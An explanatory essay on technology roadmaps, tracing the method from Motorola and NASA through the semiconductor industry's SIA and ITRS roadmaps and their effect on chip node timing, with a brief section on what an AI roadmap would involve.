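# Technology Roadmaps, and Whether Artificial Intelligence Should Have One

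## What a technology roadmap is

A technology roadmap is a document that sets performance targets for a technology, gives the dates by which its users need them, and lists the problems that engineers must solve to meet them. A roadmap for batteries or computer chips, for example, might set a target for ten years from now and identify which problems engineers must solve first, and by when. Many companies draw up roadmaps for their own products. In some fields, competing firms have written one together, with their suppliers and university researchers. The best known of these industry roadmaps, for computer chips, went through successive editions from 1992 to 2015 and is the obvious precedent for a roadmap for artificial intelligence (AI).

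### From Motorola to whole industries

The practice developed inside companies. Motorola, the American electronics firm, began drawing roadmaps in the mid-1970s because it was investing heavily in fast-changing technologies and wanted that spending to match the products it hoped to sell. Charles Willyard and Cheryl McClees described the company's method in a 1987 article. Kerr and Phaal, in their history of the practice, *Technology roadmapping*, count it as the first journal paper on the subject.

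Motorola used two kinds of roadmap. An "emerging technology" roadmap followed a single technology, forecast its progress and compared Motorola's abilities with those of its competitors. A "product technology" roadmap covered a division's whole product line in eight parts, including a technology forecast, a patent portfolio and an allocation of engineers and money. A central matrix put the product plan and the technology forecast on one timeline, so that a manager could see which product needed which technology in which year. *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020) notes that Motorola's published example, for car radios, looked ten years ahead. The eighth part was a "minority report", in which staff could propose a product or process that lacked consensus. Planning by agreement tends to lose good ideas that have few supporters, and Motorola wanted its senior managers at least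 to hear of them.

Motorola was probably not the first to make a technology roadmap. In archives, Kerr and Phaal found a 1963 chart, described as a coarse roadmap, in which NASA staff set out future space missions. It showed no dates, so Kerr and Phaal have to argue that the timing was implicit. They have firmer evidence that by 1976 NASA was running two-day workshops to plan its electronics research, aiming to increase mission capability a thousandfold and cut lifecycle cost tenfold.

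Firms have a reason to plan together as an industry when several of them find the same technology too expensive or too risky to develop alone, according to *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from the American government's Sandia National Laboratories. American chip makers did so at a workshop in 1992, and the resulting roadmap became the model for other industries. Between 1995 and 2011 the Canadian government co-sponsored 40 industry roadmaps, with more than 2,700 participating companies. Phaal cites a survey that found over 2,000 public roadmaps, in fields from energy to healthcare. He adds that companies usually keep their own roadmaps confidential, which is one reason the public chip roadmap did so much to spread the method. The IEEE, an engineers' association, publishes a successor to the chip roadmap, the *International Roadmap for Devices and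 Systems* (2024).

### Targets, alternatives and a common path

Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, reconstructed the chip industry's process from interviews with four people who had worked on it, and drew a definition from it. A technology roadmap, on her account, comes out of a cooperative planning process that identifies three things:

- common performance targets for an industry's products and manufacturing processes;
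- the alternative technologies that might meet those targets, with milestones for each;
- a common path for research and development.

Garcia and Bray show how these fit together with the example of an energy-efficient car. The planners begin with a need, fuel economy, and set targets of 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. They then translate these into targets for each area of technology. To reach 80 miles per gallon, the computer that controls the engine may have to track a certain number of variables and adjust the engine every so many milliseconds, which requires a processor of a certain speed.

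Each target may have several candidate technologies. The planners estimate how each will mature and mark the points at which they will choose a winner or drop a candidate. This is difficult because one technology may meet the first two targets and then reach its limits, while another that is useless today could meet all the later targets. A company that looks only at its next target will underfund the second technology. Where the uncertainty is high, Garcia and Bray recommend pursuing more than one candidate at once, so the common path can include several technologies.

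Garcia describes roadmapping as picking winners and losers among technologies, not companies. She argues that firms using the same technology can still compete on how they use it. But she concedes that a roadmap puts foreign competitors on the same technical footing as the domestic firms that wrote it.

### How a need becomes a date

Most of a technology roadmap fits on one page. Phaal and Muller describe the general layout in *Towards visual strategy*. Time runs from left to right, and horizontal layers show, from top to bottom, the market, products, technologies, research programmes, and resources such as money and skilled staff. In *Roadmapping Roadmapping*, Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues (2024) reduce this layout to a grid with why, what and how down the side and when along the top. According to Garcia and Bray, industry roadmaps typically cover at least the next 10 to 15 years, with intermediate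 points every three to five years. The span depends on how fast the field changes. Phaal and Muller have seen software companies plan two or three years ahead and energy planners plan a hundred years ahead.

An example shows where the dates come from. Suppose a city will ban diesel vans from January 2034, and a manufacturer wants an electric van with a range of 500 kilometres on sale that month. This need goes in the top layer. Equipping the factory and testing the van take two years, so the company must settle the design by January 2032. The design depends on a battery that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram, and the best one on the market stores 300. Turning a laboratory cell into one that a factory can make takes another three years, so the research layer must include a working 400 watt-hour cell by January 2029. Two chemistries might reach that figure. The company cannot afford to develop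 both fully, so it schedules a comparison for January 2028 and will then drop the weaker one.

The January 2029 date comes from subtracting two years and then three from January 2034, and is not a forecast. Much of the point of working it out is to learn early if the plan will miss its deadline. If the chemists reply that no cell will reach 400 watt-hours before January 2031, the van goes on sale in January 2036, two years after the ban, unless the company accepts a shorter range or shortens the factory stage. Phaal and Muller use "pull" for the demand that runs down the page, from a later market need to earlier research, and "push" for an answer like the chemists', which runs up the page from what the laboratory can do to what the company can sell. A roadmap needs both, because the company may need a battery by 2029 that the laboratory cannot produce by then.

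The van also needs a lighter motor, and depots need fast chargers. The battery, motor and chargers are complementary technologies, which means they are useful only together, so a delay in one leaves the others unused. If the motor plant opens on time and the battery comes two years late, the plant stands idle for two years. Inside one company, a manager can foresee the delay and postpone the motor plant. When separate firms make the motor, the charger and the battery, each needs a way to learn when the others will be ready, such as a shared timetable.

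Roadmapping usually starts from the target and works back to the present. A working group of the European Industrial Research Management Association, in which 27 companies took part in 1996 and 1997, compared this backward method with starting from existing technologies and asking what they might make possible. Kerr and Phaal report that the group advised companies new to roadmapping to begin with the backward method. The group also treated time as the main parameter of any roadmap.

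### Forecasts, agendas, scenarios and product plans

A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen, whether or not anyone acts on it. Roadmaps contain forecasts, such as the chemists' estimate of when a better cell will arrive, but they also set out what somebody needs and the work that would meet that need. Motorola's emerging technology roadmaps were close to being forecasts. Garcia and Bray leave that type out of their method because it follows one technology on the assumption that uses will be found, whereas their method begins with a product that people need.

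A technology roadmap without dates and performance targets is a research agenda, a list of problems worth working on. The mathematician David Hilbert published a famous one in 1900. His 23 problems occupied mathematicians throughout the following century, but he set no deadlines and no factories depended on the answers.

Scenarios describe possible, often conflicting, futures so that planners can ask how they would fare in each. In the UK Government Office for Science's *The role of Roadmapping in the Futures Toolkit* (2019), Phaal points out that scenarios alone can lack a clear route from today's decisions to the futures they describe. A roadmap supplies that route. Phaal also acknowledges that roadmapping is not a strong analytical method, and that planners must usually use other methods to find out whether the future they are planning for is likely. Scenarios and roadmaps work well together.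 For the efficient car, Garcia and Bray suggest considering one scenario with a major oil discovery and another with an oil shock, then looking for the needs that hold in both.

The word "roadmap" causes most confusion inside companies. Software firms often publish a "product roadmap" that lists coming features by quarter. Kerr and Phaal object that this is a release schedule. It shows customers what the firm intends to ship, and it need not mention any problem the firm does not yet know how to solve. An industry roadmap leaves out individual products. The cover of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007), the worldwide version of the chip roadmap, states that the document is for technology assessment only and disregards commercial considerations about particular products. Rival firms could hardly write a joint roadmap any other way, because the research they can share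 is pre-competitive, meaning that it does not decide which of them wins customers.

### Part prediction, part commitment

In the 1992 chip roadmap, feature size, the width of the smallest structures printed on a chip, was to fall from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, write that these figures followed the historical trend, and to that extent they were a prediction. But Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at the American chip makers' research consortium, also report that many organisations later used the roadmap to set their development plans and rank their investments. The figures therefore also became targets that firms spent money to reach.

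People who made roadmaps have described them both as predictions and as guidance. Garcia's report calls the chip industry's assumption about what it would need in 15 years "a learned guess", and elsewhere lists "targets for acceleration" among the things a roadmap provides. The foreword to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) describes the document as a prediction of the industry's main trends and, in the next sentence, as guidance for the industry.

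A roadmap commits a company more firmly in the near term than in the long term. Phaal and Muller regard the coming year as the most important part of a company's roadmap, because it turns into actions that the company will pay for, while the ten-year part works more like a radar. Muller, writing separately, adds that medium-term roadmaps become budgets and plans that bind everyone involved. Kerr and Phaal cite a 2005 field study in which the chief executive of the chip maker Intel said that the company's core decisions "are basically technology roadmap decisions".

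A roadmap is hard to judge by its record because it is both a forecast and a plan. When an industry meets a target on the stated date, the forecast may have been good, or the firms may have met the target because they had all planned to. When the industry meets a target early, the roadmap may have been too cautious, or it may have worked by giving every firm a date to beat. Comparing targets with results cannot separate these explanations, which requires evidence of what firms did differently because the roadmap existed.

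### What would count as an AI roadmap

Phaal complains that many documents now called "roadmaps" have nothing to do with the method, and he partly blames the 2003 "Roadmap for Peace" in the Middle East. That plan had phases, target dates and benchmarks. Its sponsors consulted the Israelis and the Palestinians, but Kerr and Phaal point out that neither took a direct part in writing it. Garcia's interviews suggest that this matters because the people who have to do the work believe in targets they helped to set. For that reason, she considers a workshop indispensable and says a survey can't replace it in a competitive industry.

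An AI roadmap in the technical sense would specify something measurable about AI systems, the levels it should reach, the years in which someone needs those levels, and the unsolved problems in the way, with candidate solutions to each. The measure could be capability, or it could be something else, such as how reliably developers can detect that a model is deceiving them. A government strategy for AI that lists laws to pass and sums to spend is a policy document. A company's announcement that it expects a certain system by a certain year is a forecast or a product plan, and a list of open problems in AI safety is a research agenda. Some documents will fall in between. For example, one that has targets, dates and problems is still a technology roadmap without the support of the companies that would have to meet the targets, but it is only a prediction until they commit to it.

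## How the semiconductor industry built its roadmap

A computer chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines print a pattern on the wafer with light, a step called lithography. Other machines etch the pattern and add new material, and the cycle repeats until the wafer carries transistors and several levels of metal wiring. The factory then cuts the wafer into chips and seals each one in a package. To shrink the features in the pattern, a chip maker needs better versions of almost every machine and material at about the same time, and it buys many of them from other firms. The chip roadmap grew out of attempts to have these complementary technologies ready together.

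### Two earlier plans

In 1987, under heavy competition from Japan, American chip makers and the federal government formed SEMATECH, a consortium to work on shared manufacturing problems. Between June 1987 and March 1988, about 20 planners from its future member companies ran workshops to decide what the consortium should do. Spencer and Seidel count the results as the first semiconductor technology roadmaps. At the first workshop, in Monterey, California, participants compared American firms with foreign rivals and picked topics for about 30 more workshops, from lithography to robotics. The aim was to make American manufacturers competitive again by 1990 to 1993.

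Participants at the lithography workshop saw that firms had to choose a new printing machine soon if they wanted 0.35-micrometre features in 1993, because such machines take so long to develop. They listed the options, including X-rays, and worked out which masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments each would need. But they missed the solution that chip makers settled on only in 1994, which was to extend an existing ultraviolet method, known as I-line, to 0.35 micrometres.

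The second plan came from Washington. Congress had created a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988, and in April 1991 its technology group and the White House science office held a workshop in North Carolina for nearly 100 people. The resulting report, *MicroTech 2000*, set a single goal of having a one-gigabit memory chip, with 0.12-micrometre features, in early production by 2000. That was about one generation ahead of the forecasts. Features would have to shrink to 0.35 micrometres in 1993, 0.25 in 1996 and 0.18 in 1998. According to Spencer and Seidel, people in the industry generally thought that engineers could go this fast, but questioned whether it would be profitable.

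By then the government was hearing from SEMATECH, the advisory committee and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an older organization through which chip makers supported research. Owen Williams of Motorola, who later chaired the group that coordinated the roadmap, said in an interview with Nesdore, in *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*, that each of the three was telling officials, "You need to do my program to save the semiconductor industry." Williams said the industry began writing roadmaps because it needed to speak with one voice.

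The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip makers' trade body, took over the work at the advisory committee's request. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, led the SIA's technology committee. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially, is named after him. The SIA decided to set out what the industry would need for each of the next five generations of chips, up to 2007, whereas *MicroTech 2000* had aimed at one product in one year.

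### Six months of drafts and three days in Texas

A steering committee of 20 senior executives from industry and government began work about six months before the workshop. As Garcia reconstructs the process, the committee met for a day every three to four weeks. It divided the technology into 11 areas and appointed a chair and co-chair for each area's working group. The groups covered lithography, interconnect (the wiring between transistors), packaging, materials, chip design and several aspects of running a factory. The committee at first opposed a group on environment, safety and health but then relented.

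The chairs proposed members for their groups, and the steering committee added and removed names. The committee wanted suppliers, universities and government represented alongside the chip makers, and it made sure that no company dominated any group. Most of the people it chose were senior technical managers who also understood the business. Members could not send substitutes.

Each chair then wrote a draft roadmap, known as a "strawman", for the group to argue over. Two weeks before the workshop, members received about 25 pages containing the draft, a review of the current technology and an agenda. Garcia's interviewees told her that everything written in advance changed at least a little.

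About 200 people met at a hotel in Irving, Texas, from 17 to 19 November 1992. They worked in groups from seven in the morning until at least ten at night. After the first full day, each group's chair gave all the participants a 15-minute progress report so that the groups could compare their plans. The lithography group, for example, had to talk to the interconnect and materials groups. Joint and separate sessions alternated until the groups agreed or reached the final session, where they openly debated any remaining disagreements.

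The interconnect group's papers, which Garcia reprints, show why the groups had to negotiate. Six days before the workshop, the group's chair, Thomas Seidel, wrote to members that he saw at least two potential "show stoppers". One was heat, since dense, fast chips would run into the limits of their packages. The packaging experts were in another group. Seidel's agenda set aside time to check results with other groups, and separate time for customers and suppliers to check the results with each other.

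Participants had to discuss only what the industry needed. Many of them had a technology to sell or a research programme to fund, so the organisers put a crystal bowl in each room, and anyone who strayed from that subject paid a fine into it. Groups also could not propose new organisations or assume a significant increase in industry spending. The manufacturing systems group split into three camps, and the organisers had to assign it two facilitators.

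The chairs stayed an extra day to write up the results, and the steering committee had a combined draft by the following Tuesday. In 1993 the SIA published two documents, one of conclusions for officials in Washington and one of technical reports for engineers. The roadmap concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with fabrication, and SEMATECH's board responded the same year by ordering new work in those areas.

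### How one target becomes many requirements

Before the workshop, consultants who had held senior industry posts prepared a table of overall chip characteristics and a set of cost targets. Every working group started from these figures. The table below gives four rows from the 1992 roadmap, as Spencer and Seidel print it, and adds a fifth, calculated by multiplying chip area by processing cost and dividing by the number of megabits.

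| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Megabits per memory chip | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Memory chip area (square mm) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wafer processing cost ($ per square cm) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| Silicon cost per megabit (cents) | 33 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

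With these figures fixed, each group could work out what its technology had to deliver. The third edition, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), shows this reasoning for wiring. Smaller features allow more transistors on a chip, which need more wiring. In 1997 the most advanced processors had six levels of wiring. With the same metals, insulators and design methods, they would need 14 as features approached 100 nanometres (0.1 micrometres). But the overall table allowed only seven or eight levels in that generation, due in 2006. The interconnect engineers therefore needed copper in place of aluminium, and better insulators than silicon dioxide. Copper also needed a barrier material to stop it spreading into the rest of the chip.

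The machines that print chips expose one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and a chip should fit inside that rectangle, so chip area set a requirement for the machines. For 1999, the 1997 edition lists a new memory chip of 400 square millimetres and a rectangle of 25 by 32 millimetres, which has enough area for two chips. For 2012, it lists a new memory chip of 1,580 square millimetres and a rectangle of only 1,300, which is too small for the chip.

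Cost also became a requirement. Spencer and Seidel write that the 1992 roadmap was the first in the industry to make production cost a key measure. The planners divided the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer among the manufacturing steps, allotting 35 percent to lithography and 25 percent to etching and the levels of metal wiring. At $4.00 per square centimetre, lithography could cost $1.40, or about $440 for a whole 200-millimetre wafer. If a chip needed 20 printed layers, each could cost $22 per wafer. By 2007 lithography's share would come to about $1.22 per square centimetre, so lithographers had to print features a fifth as wide for 13 percent less money.

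The budget also made the groups depend on one another, because a group that overspent left less for the rest. The 1999 roadmap put lithography above 35 percent of the cost of making chips, according to the *Executive Millennium Report* (2000), a survey of equipment suppliers by the trade magazine *Solid State Technology*.

### What the 1992 table asked of engineers

The step from 1992 to 1995 shows how the rows of the table depend on one another. Memory chips had to hold four times as many bits, going from 16 to 64 megabits. Shrinking features from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometres fits (0.5/0.35)², or 2.04, times as many into the same area. Enlarging the chip from 132 to 200 square millimetres gives another factor of 1.52. Together these give a factor of 3.1, so the remaining factor of about 1.3 had to come from better design, such as a more compact memory cell.

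The same figures give the cost of the silicon. The 1992 chip covers 1.32 square centimetres at $4.00 per square centimetre, so it costs $5.28, or 33 cents per megabit. The 1995 chip covers 2.00 square centimetres at $3.90, so it costs $7.80, or 12.2 cents per megabit. The cost per megabit falls by a factor of 2.7 in three years, or 28 percent a year. This calculation ignores packaging and yield (the share of chips that work). Even so, the result is within the 25 to 30 percent a year that Spencer and Seidel give for the industry's productivity improvement over nearly three decades. Over all 15 years of the table, the silicon cost per megabit falls between 28 and 29 percent a year.

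If lithography had reached only 0.40 micrometres by 1995, a 64-megabit chip with the same design improvement would have needed 261 square millimetres. It would have cost $10.19 instead of $7.80, and the cost per megabit would have fallen by about 22 percent a year instead of 28. The packaging engineers would have had to house a chip 30 percent larger than they had planned for.

Better design had to multiply the number of bits by about 1.3 in each of the first four steps, but by nearly 2 in the last, from 2004 to 2007. In that step, smaller features contributed a factor of only 1.44 and larger chips 1.43. The planners had kept the fourfold increase in bits but let features shrink more slowly.

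### Revision, and a wider membership

The SIA intended from the start to renew the roadmap periodically. For the 1994 edition, eight working groups reached agreement, and almost 300 people then debated their summaries at a one-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the process cost about $1 million a year.

Most of the targets changed little in the 1994 edition. The feature size for 2004 moved from 0.12 to 0.13 micrometres, and the planners added a 0.07 micrometre generation for 2010. The 1992 table had given a range of 200 to 400 millimetres for wafers from 2001 onwards, which was of little help to firms designing machines to handle them. The new edition set the size at 300 millimetres for the 0.18 and 0.13 micrometre generations.

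The 1994 planners assumed that Moore's law, which they took to mean a quadrupling of complexity every three years, would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the planners kept the trend because they could not agree on when or how fast progress would slow. Planning by consensus tends to have this result, because rivals who disagree about when a trend will end can still agree to extend it. The targets were therefore weak evidence that the trend would continue.

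Reviews became larger and the editing stricter. In May 1997 the organisers invited 650 people to Austin to criticise the draft of the third edition, and 330 came. Four teams worked on the table of overall characteristics, revising it several times as the working groups' detailed plans exposed inconsistencies. Some topics, such as measurement and defects, had come up in every group in 1994, so the 1997 edition had four "crosscut" groups for them alongside the seven main ones. Williams told Nesdore that three years between editions had been too long because the technology had moved too fast.

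The roadmap began as a way to defend American leadership. But by the late 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers had factories and partnerships in many countries, and a purely American plan left out much of the industry. In April 1998 the SIA invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Together they revised the 1997 tables that year and published the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS, in 1999. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) reports that they then revised it fully in odd-numbered years and partially in even-numbered years until 2013.

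By the 2003 edition of the ITRS, 936 experts were taking part, 42 percent of them from the United States. Chip makers provided 59 percent of the experts, and equipment suppliers and research organisations provided about a fifth each. The mix varied with the subject. Equipment suppliers made up 58 percent of the interconnect group, which had urgent manufacturing problems, but 8 percent of those working on devices for the distant future.

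A central committee still set the overall targets first. Its members thought working groups tended to be cautious about their own technologies, and they used the overall targets to counter that caution. A group could also link any of its requirements to a row of the overall table. If the committee brought that row forward by a year, every requirement linked to it moved forward a year too, and the group then reviewed the result. Without such a rule, changing one date would have made hundreds of others inconsistent with it.

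### The dated list of unsolved problems

The working groups recorded their requirements in tables with a row for each requirement and a column for each year. By 1997 they also marked each number according to whether anyone knew how to achieve it. The 2003 edition of the ITRS defined the markings as follows:

- white: manufacturers have a solution and are optimising it;
- yellow: a solution that manufacturers could use is known;
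- interim (new in 2003): a workaround will allow production to start on time, and engineers will improve on it later;
- red: nobody knows of a solution that could work in a factory.

One row in the 1997 edition gives the area of a memory cell, the structure that stores a single bit. Korczynski (1998), in *Serious trade-offs challenge process integration*, reports that the entry for 2003, when features would measure 130 nanometres, was 0.09 square micrometres, with no known solution. The cell had to be this small because a new memory chip in 2003 was to hold 4.29 billion bits on 560 square millimetres. At 0.09 square micrometres each, the cells would take up 386 square millimetres, leaving about 30 percent of the chip for everything else. At 0.13 square micrometres, they would fill the chip. Korczynski writes that meeting the target would take fundamental changes in materials, cell design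 and memory architecture.

The first red entry in each row of the tables identifies an unsolved problem and the deadline for solving it. The Semiconductor Industry Association compiled a list of these in 1997 for metrology, the measurement of features and defects during manufacturing. Of seven critical needs, one already had no known solution. That number rose to two for the 180-nanometre generation, due in 1999, then to three for 2003 and six for 2009. A research agenda could have listed the same seven needs, but it would not have shown laboratories which of them would hold up a factory first.

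Researchers could also tell from the dates how much choice remained. In 1997 factories were already producing 250-nanometre chips, and engineers had chosen the methods for 180 nanometres. For 130 nanometres they were still testing whether several methods worked at all. For 100 nanometres and below, X-rays, electron beams, ion beams and extreme ultraviolet light were all still candidates. The SIA had less to offer suppliers at these sizes, because it could say when the industry would need a new printing method but not which one it would choose. Steve Robinson, the president of Shipley Microelectronics, which made light-sensitive coatings, told Solid State Technology that without agreement on the next printing method his company had to research coatings for several at once.

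Where the industry had settled on a method, a supplier could turn a roadmap target into a specification for its own machine. For example, the 1999 edition called for keeping variation in the smallest features below 7 nanometres to reach the 100-nanometre generation by 2005. Ardy Johnson, a vice-president of the equipment maker FSI, calculated that the coating and developing process had to keep its share of the variation below 6 nanometres by 2002 and below 4 by 2005. He reported that FSI had already kept it below 3.5 nanometres across a single wafer.

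Readers often misunderstood the red entries. The 2003 ITRS insisted that they were warnings, not targets. It divided them into values that the industry expected to reach, perhaps late, and values that it would never reach, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would stop. Both kinds appeared in the same red. People in the industry came to call the red region of the tables the "Red Brick Wall". In the 2001 edition, most of it lay within five years.

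Williams worried about a different mistake. The working groups listed some potential solutions to show researchers what others were trying, but he told Nesdore that funding agencies too often treated these lists as complete and would not pay for anything else. He also said that the roadmap was not meant to pick winners or losers, which is hard to reconcile with Garcia's description of roadmapping as picking winners and losers among technologies. In principle the groups specified only needs, but a funder deciding what to support would naturally look at the solutions they had named.

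The red entries helped direct money towards the most distant problems. The 1997 roadmap warned that the industry was short of ideas for meeting many of the later requirements, and that research funding had at best stayed constant while the problems multiplied. That year the SIA set up the Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation to manage a new programme of university research centres. The programme, created with equipment suppliers and the Department of Defense, was meant to work on some of the hardest problems expected soon after 2000.

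## Whether the shared timetable sped up chip development

From the 1970s until the mid-1990s, chip makers moved to a new technology node (a generation of manufacturing technology named after its feature size) about every three years. The interval then fell to about two years and stayed there until 2014. In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), the economist Kenneth Flamm concluded that the roadmap appears to have helped cause the change. There is a good theoretical reason to expect a roadmap to have this effect, but the historical evidence is weaker because several other things changed in the same years and the early roadmaps still showed three-year steps.

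### Why suppliers wait for one another

A new lithography machine is useful only with matching masks, light-sensitive coatings called resists, and metrology tools, which come from different firms. A resist maker that finishes a year before the machine is ready has paid for its research early and can't sell the new resist until then.

Suppose a machine maker and a resist maker can each have a product for the next node ready in three years, as usual, and make a profit of $50 million from it. Either could spend an extra $40 million to be ready in two. If both do, chip makers start buying a year sooner, and each supplier takes in another $60 million, which raises its profit to $70 million. If only one does, it takes in nothing more and its profit falls to $10 million, while the other still makes $50 million. The table gives the machine maker's profit first and the resist maker's second, in millions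 of dollars.

| | Resist ready in two years | Resist ready in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ready in two years | 70, 70 | 10, 50 |
| Machine ready in three years | 50, 10 | 50, 50 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. If both plan on two years, a firm that switches to three loses $20 million. If both plan on three, a firm that switches to two loses $40 million. Both firms would prefer the two-year outcome, but they can stay in the three-year one indefinitely, because each does better planning on three years as long as it expects the other to do the same.

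The machine maker should hurry only if it thinks the resist maker is more than two-thirds likely to hurry as well. At exactly two-thirds, hurrying brings an average of $50 million, the same as waiting. The problem gets worse with more suppliers. Add a mask maker and a metrology firm, and suppose the extra sales come only if all four products are ready. If the machine maker thinks each of the other three is 80 percent likely to hurry, and that they decide independently, the chance that all three will hurry is 0.8³, or 51 percent. That is below two-thirds, so the machine maker should wait. It should hurry only if it thinks each of the others is more than about 87 percent likely to do so.

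A public date can move the industry from the slow outcome to the fast one without paying or punishing anyone. If the firms announce together that they are planning for two years, each supplier has a reason to expect the others to hurry, so its best plan is to hurry too. It also helps if the customers take part. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, suggests that when a large group of chip makers announced very specific targets, suppliers may have had a credible reason to expect a faster cycle, and that this expectation may have sped it up. He adds that it may be impossible to separate this effect from the effect of the coordination itself.

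A roadmap can help firms choose between paces that are already feasible and profitable, but it can't make an unprofitable pace worth keeping. In the example, a public date of three years would work just as well, and would keep the industry in the slow outcome. But if being ready early cost an extra $70 million instead of $40 million, hurrying would lose money even if every firm did it.

### From three years to two

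In 1992 SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium, adopted a new long-range plan under a new chief executive, William Spencer. Flamm reports that one aim was to cut the time between nodes at member companies from three years to two. The roadmap was a crucial part of this strategy.

The 1992 and 1994 editions of the roadmap, however, kept to three-year steps. *MicroTech 2000*, the government-sponsored plan of 1991, did have two-year steps, but many in the industry doubted it would pay. The table below compares the planned dates given by Spencer and Seidel with the years the nodes arrived, according to Flamm.

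| Feature size | *MicroTech 2000* | 1994 roadmap | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres (120 in *MicroTech 2000*) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry was about a year behind the plan it had doubted, but one to three years ahead of its own plan. After the 250-nanometre node arrived early, the 1997 edition of the roadmap kept the two-year interval by scheduling 180 nanometres for 1999, but it didn't schedule 130 nanometres until 2003. The 1999 edition called for a return to a longer cycle, but chip makers ignored it and introduced 130 nanometres in 2001.

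These dates don't fit well with the simplest version of the coordination argument, in which firms hurried because the roadmap gave them an early date. In 1994 the published date for 250 nanometres was 1998, so if the roadmap sped firms up before 1997, it must have done so in some other way. Perhaps SEMATECH's two-year goal mattered more than the published table, since many of the same companies were involved in both. Or perhaps suppliers finished sooner because they knew what the others were working on and where the gaps were.

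Even the date of the change is in dispute. In a later paper, *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2018) notes that the roadmaps originally put the start of the two-year cycle in 1995, and that editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. He finds the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive, but his comparison of Intel with the makers of memory chips gives some support to the later date. It implies that the memory makers, who then led in manufacturing, reached 350 nanometres in 1994 and 250 in 1997. The 250-nanometre node therefore still took them three years, and it came a year ahead of the roadmap because they had also been early with the 350-nanometre node.

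A speed-up in 1998 would fit the coordination argument, because the roadmap's 1997 edition had just adopted a two-year step. If the industry instead sped up in 1995, it did so while the published timetable still had three-year steps.

### What the price figures can show

Chip prices fell much faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Flamm adjusted prices for quality, so that a better chip at the same price counts as a price cut. After this adjustment, microprocessor prices fell by 40.4 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 61.9 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Prices of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, fell by 7.8 percent and 53.5 percent a year over the same periods.

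More frequent nodes can explain only part of this. Flamm estimated how much with a simple cost model. Each new node makes features about 30 percent narrower, so a component takes up half the area. If the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon stays the same, each component costs half as much. Halving the cost every three years means a fall of 21 percent a year, and halving it every two years means 29 percent. Designers of memory chips also saved space through cleverer layouts, which raises the two figures to 30 and 41 percent. Moving from three-year to two-year nodes should therefore have added about 11 percentage points to the annual fall in memory prices, but the actual change was 46 points.

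Part of the gap comes from the starting point, because memory prices had fallen unusually slowly in the early 1990s, after a decade of trade disputes over memory chips. Flamm also thinks that much of the later plunge was temporary, and lists swings in demand, stronger competition and shorter product lives among the likely causes. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially, so some of the fall in their prices came out of Intel's profits rather than from better technology.

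Prices also began to fall for products that gain little from new nodes, such as diodes, which are single components and so benefit little when engineers can pack more components onto a chip. The prices of diodes and similar simple devices had been rising 4.3 percent a year, but after 1995 they fell 9.0 percent a year. Flamm takes the breadth of the change as a sign that faster innovation in manufacturing reached the whole industry, but it could equally be a sign that something other than new nodes was pushing down prices everywhere.

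Flamm estimated directly how much the faster introduction of new nodes lowered microprocessor prices. About half of the fall in price came from cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half, or 8 to 17 percent of the total, came from the move to a new node every two years. He regards this as an underestimate because it leaves out the faster switching of smaller transistors. He concludes that the shorter cycle played a significant but not predominant role. His estimate does not show whether the roadmap made the nodes come faster.

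### Competitors, Intel and the Internet boom

Competition was increasing at the same time, as Korean firms had become major chip producers and Taiwanese firms were catching up quickly. Flamm calls the faster introduction of new technology a logical response to this pressure, and says it is "far from clear" that the American roadmap and consortium were solely responsible.

Intel had its own reason to speed up. After it left the memory business in 1985, its factories fell behind those of the memory makers, by two years at 1,000 nanometres in 1989 and by three years at 800 nanometres in 1991. According to Flamm, Intel responded by adopting new nodes every two years while the rest of the industry kept to three, and it caught up in 1997. Its first two-year step, from 1989 to 1991, came before the November 1992 workshop that produced the Semiconductor Industry Association's first roadmap.

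Catching up cannot explain what happened after 1997, though. A firm that is behind can use equipment that suppliers have already developed for the leaders. Once Intel had caught up, it needed suppliers to develop new machines and materials every two years, and a roadmap could help with that. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Gordon Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation, because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment. If Lécuyer is right, the roadmap and Intel's planning are not really competing explanations, since Intel used the roadmap to carry out its plans.

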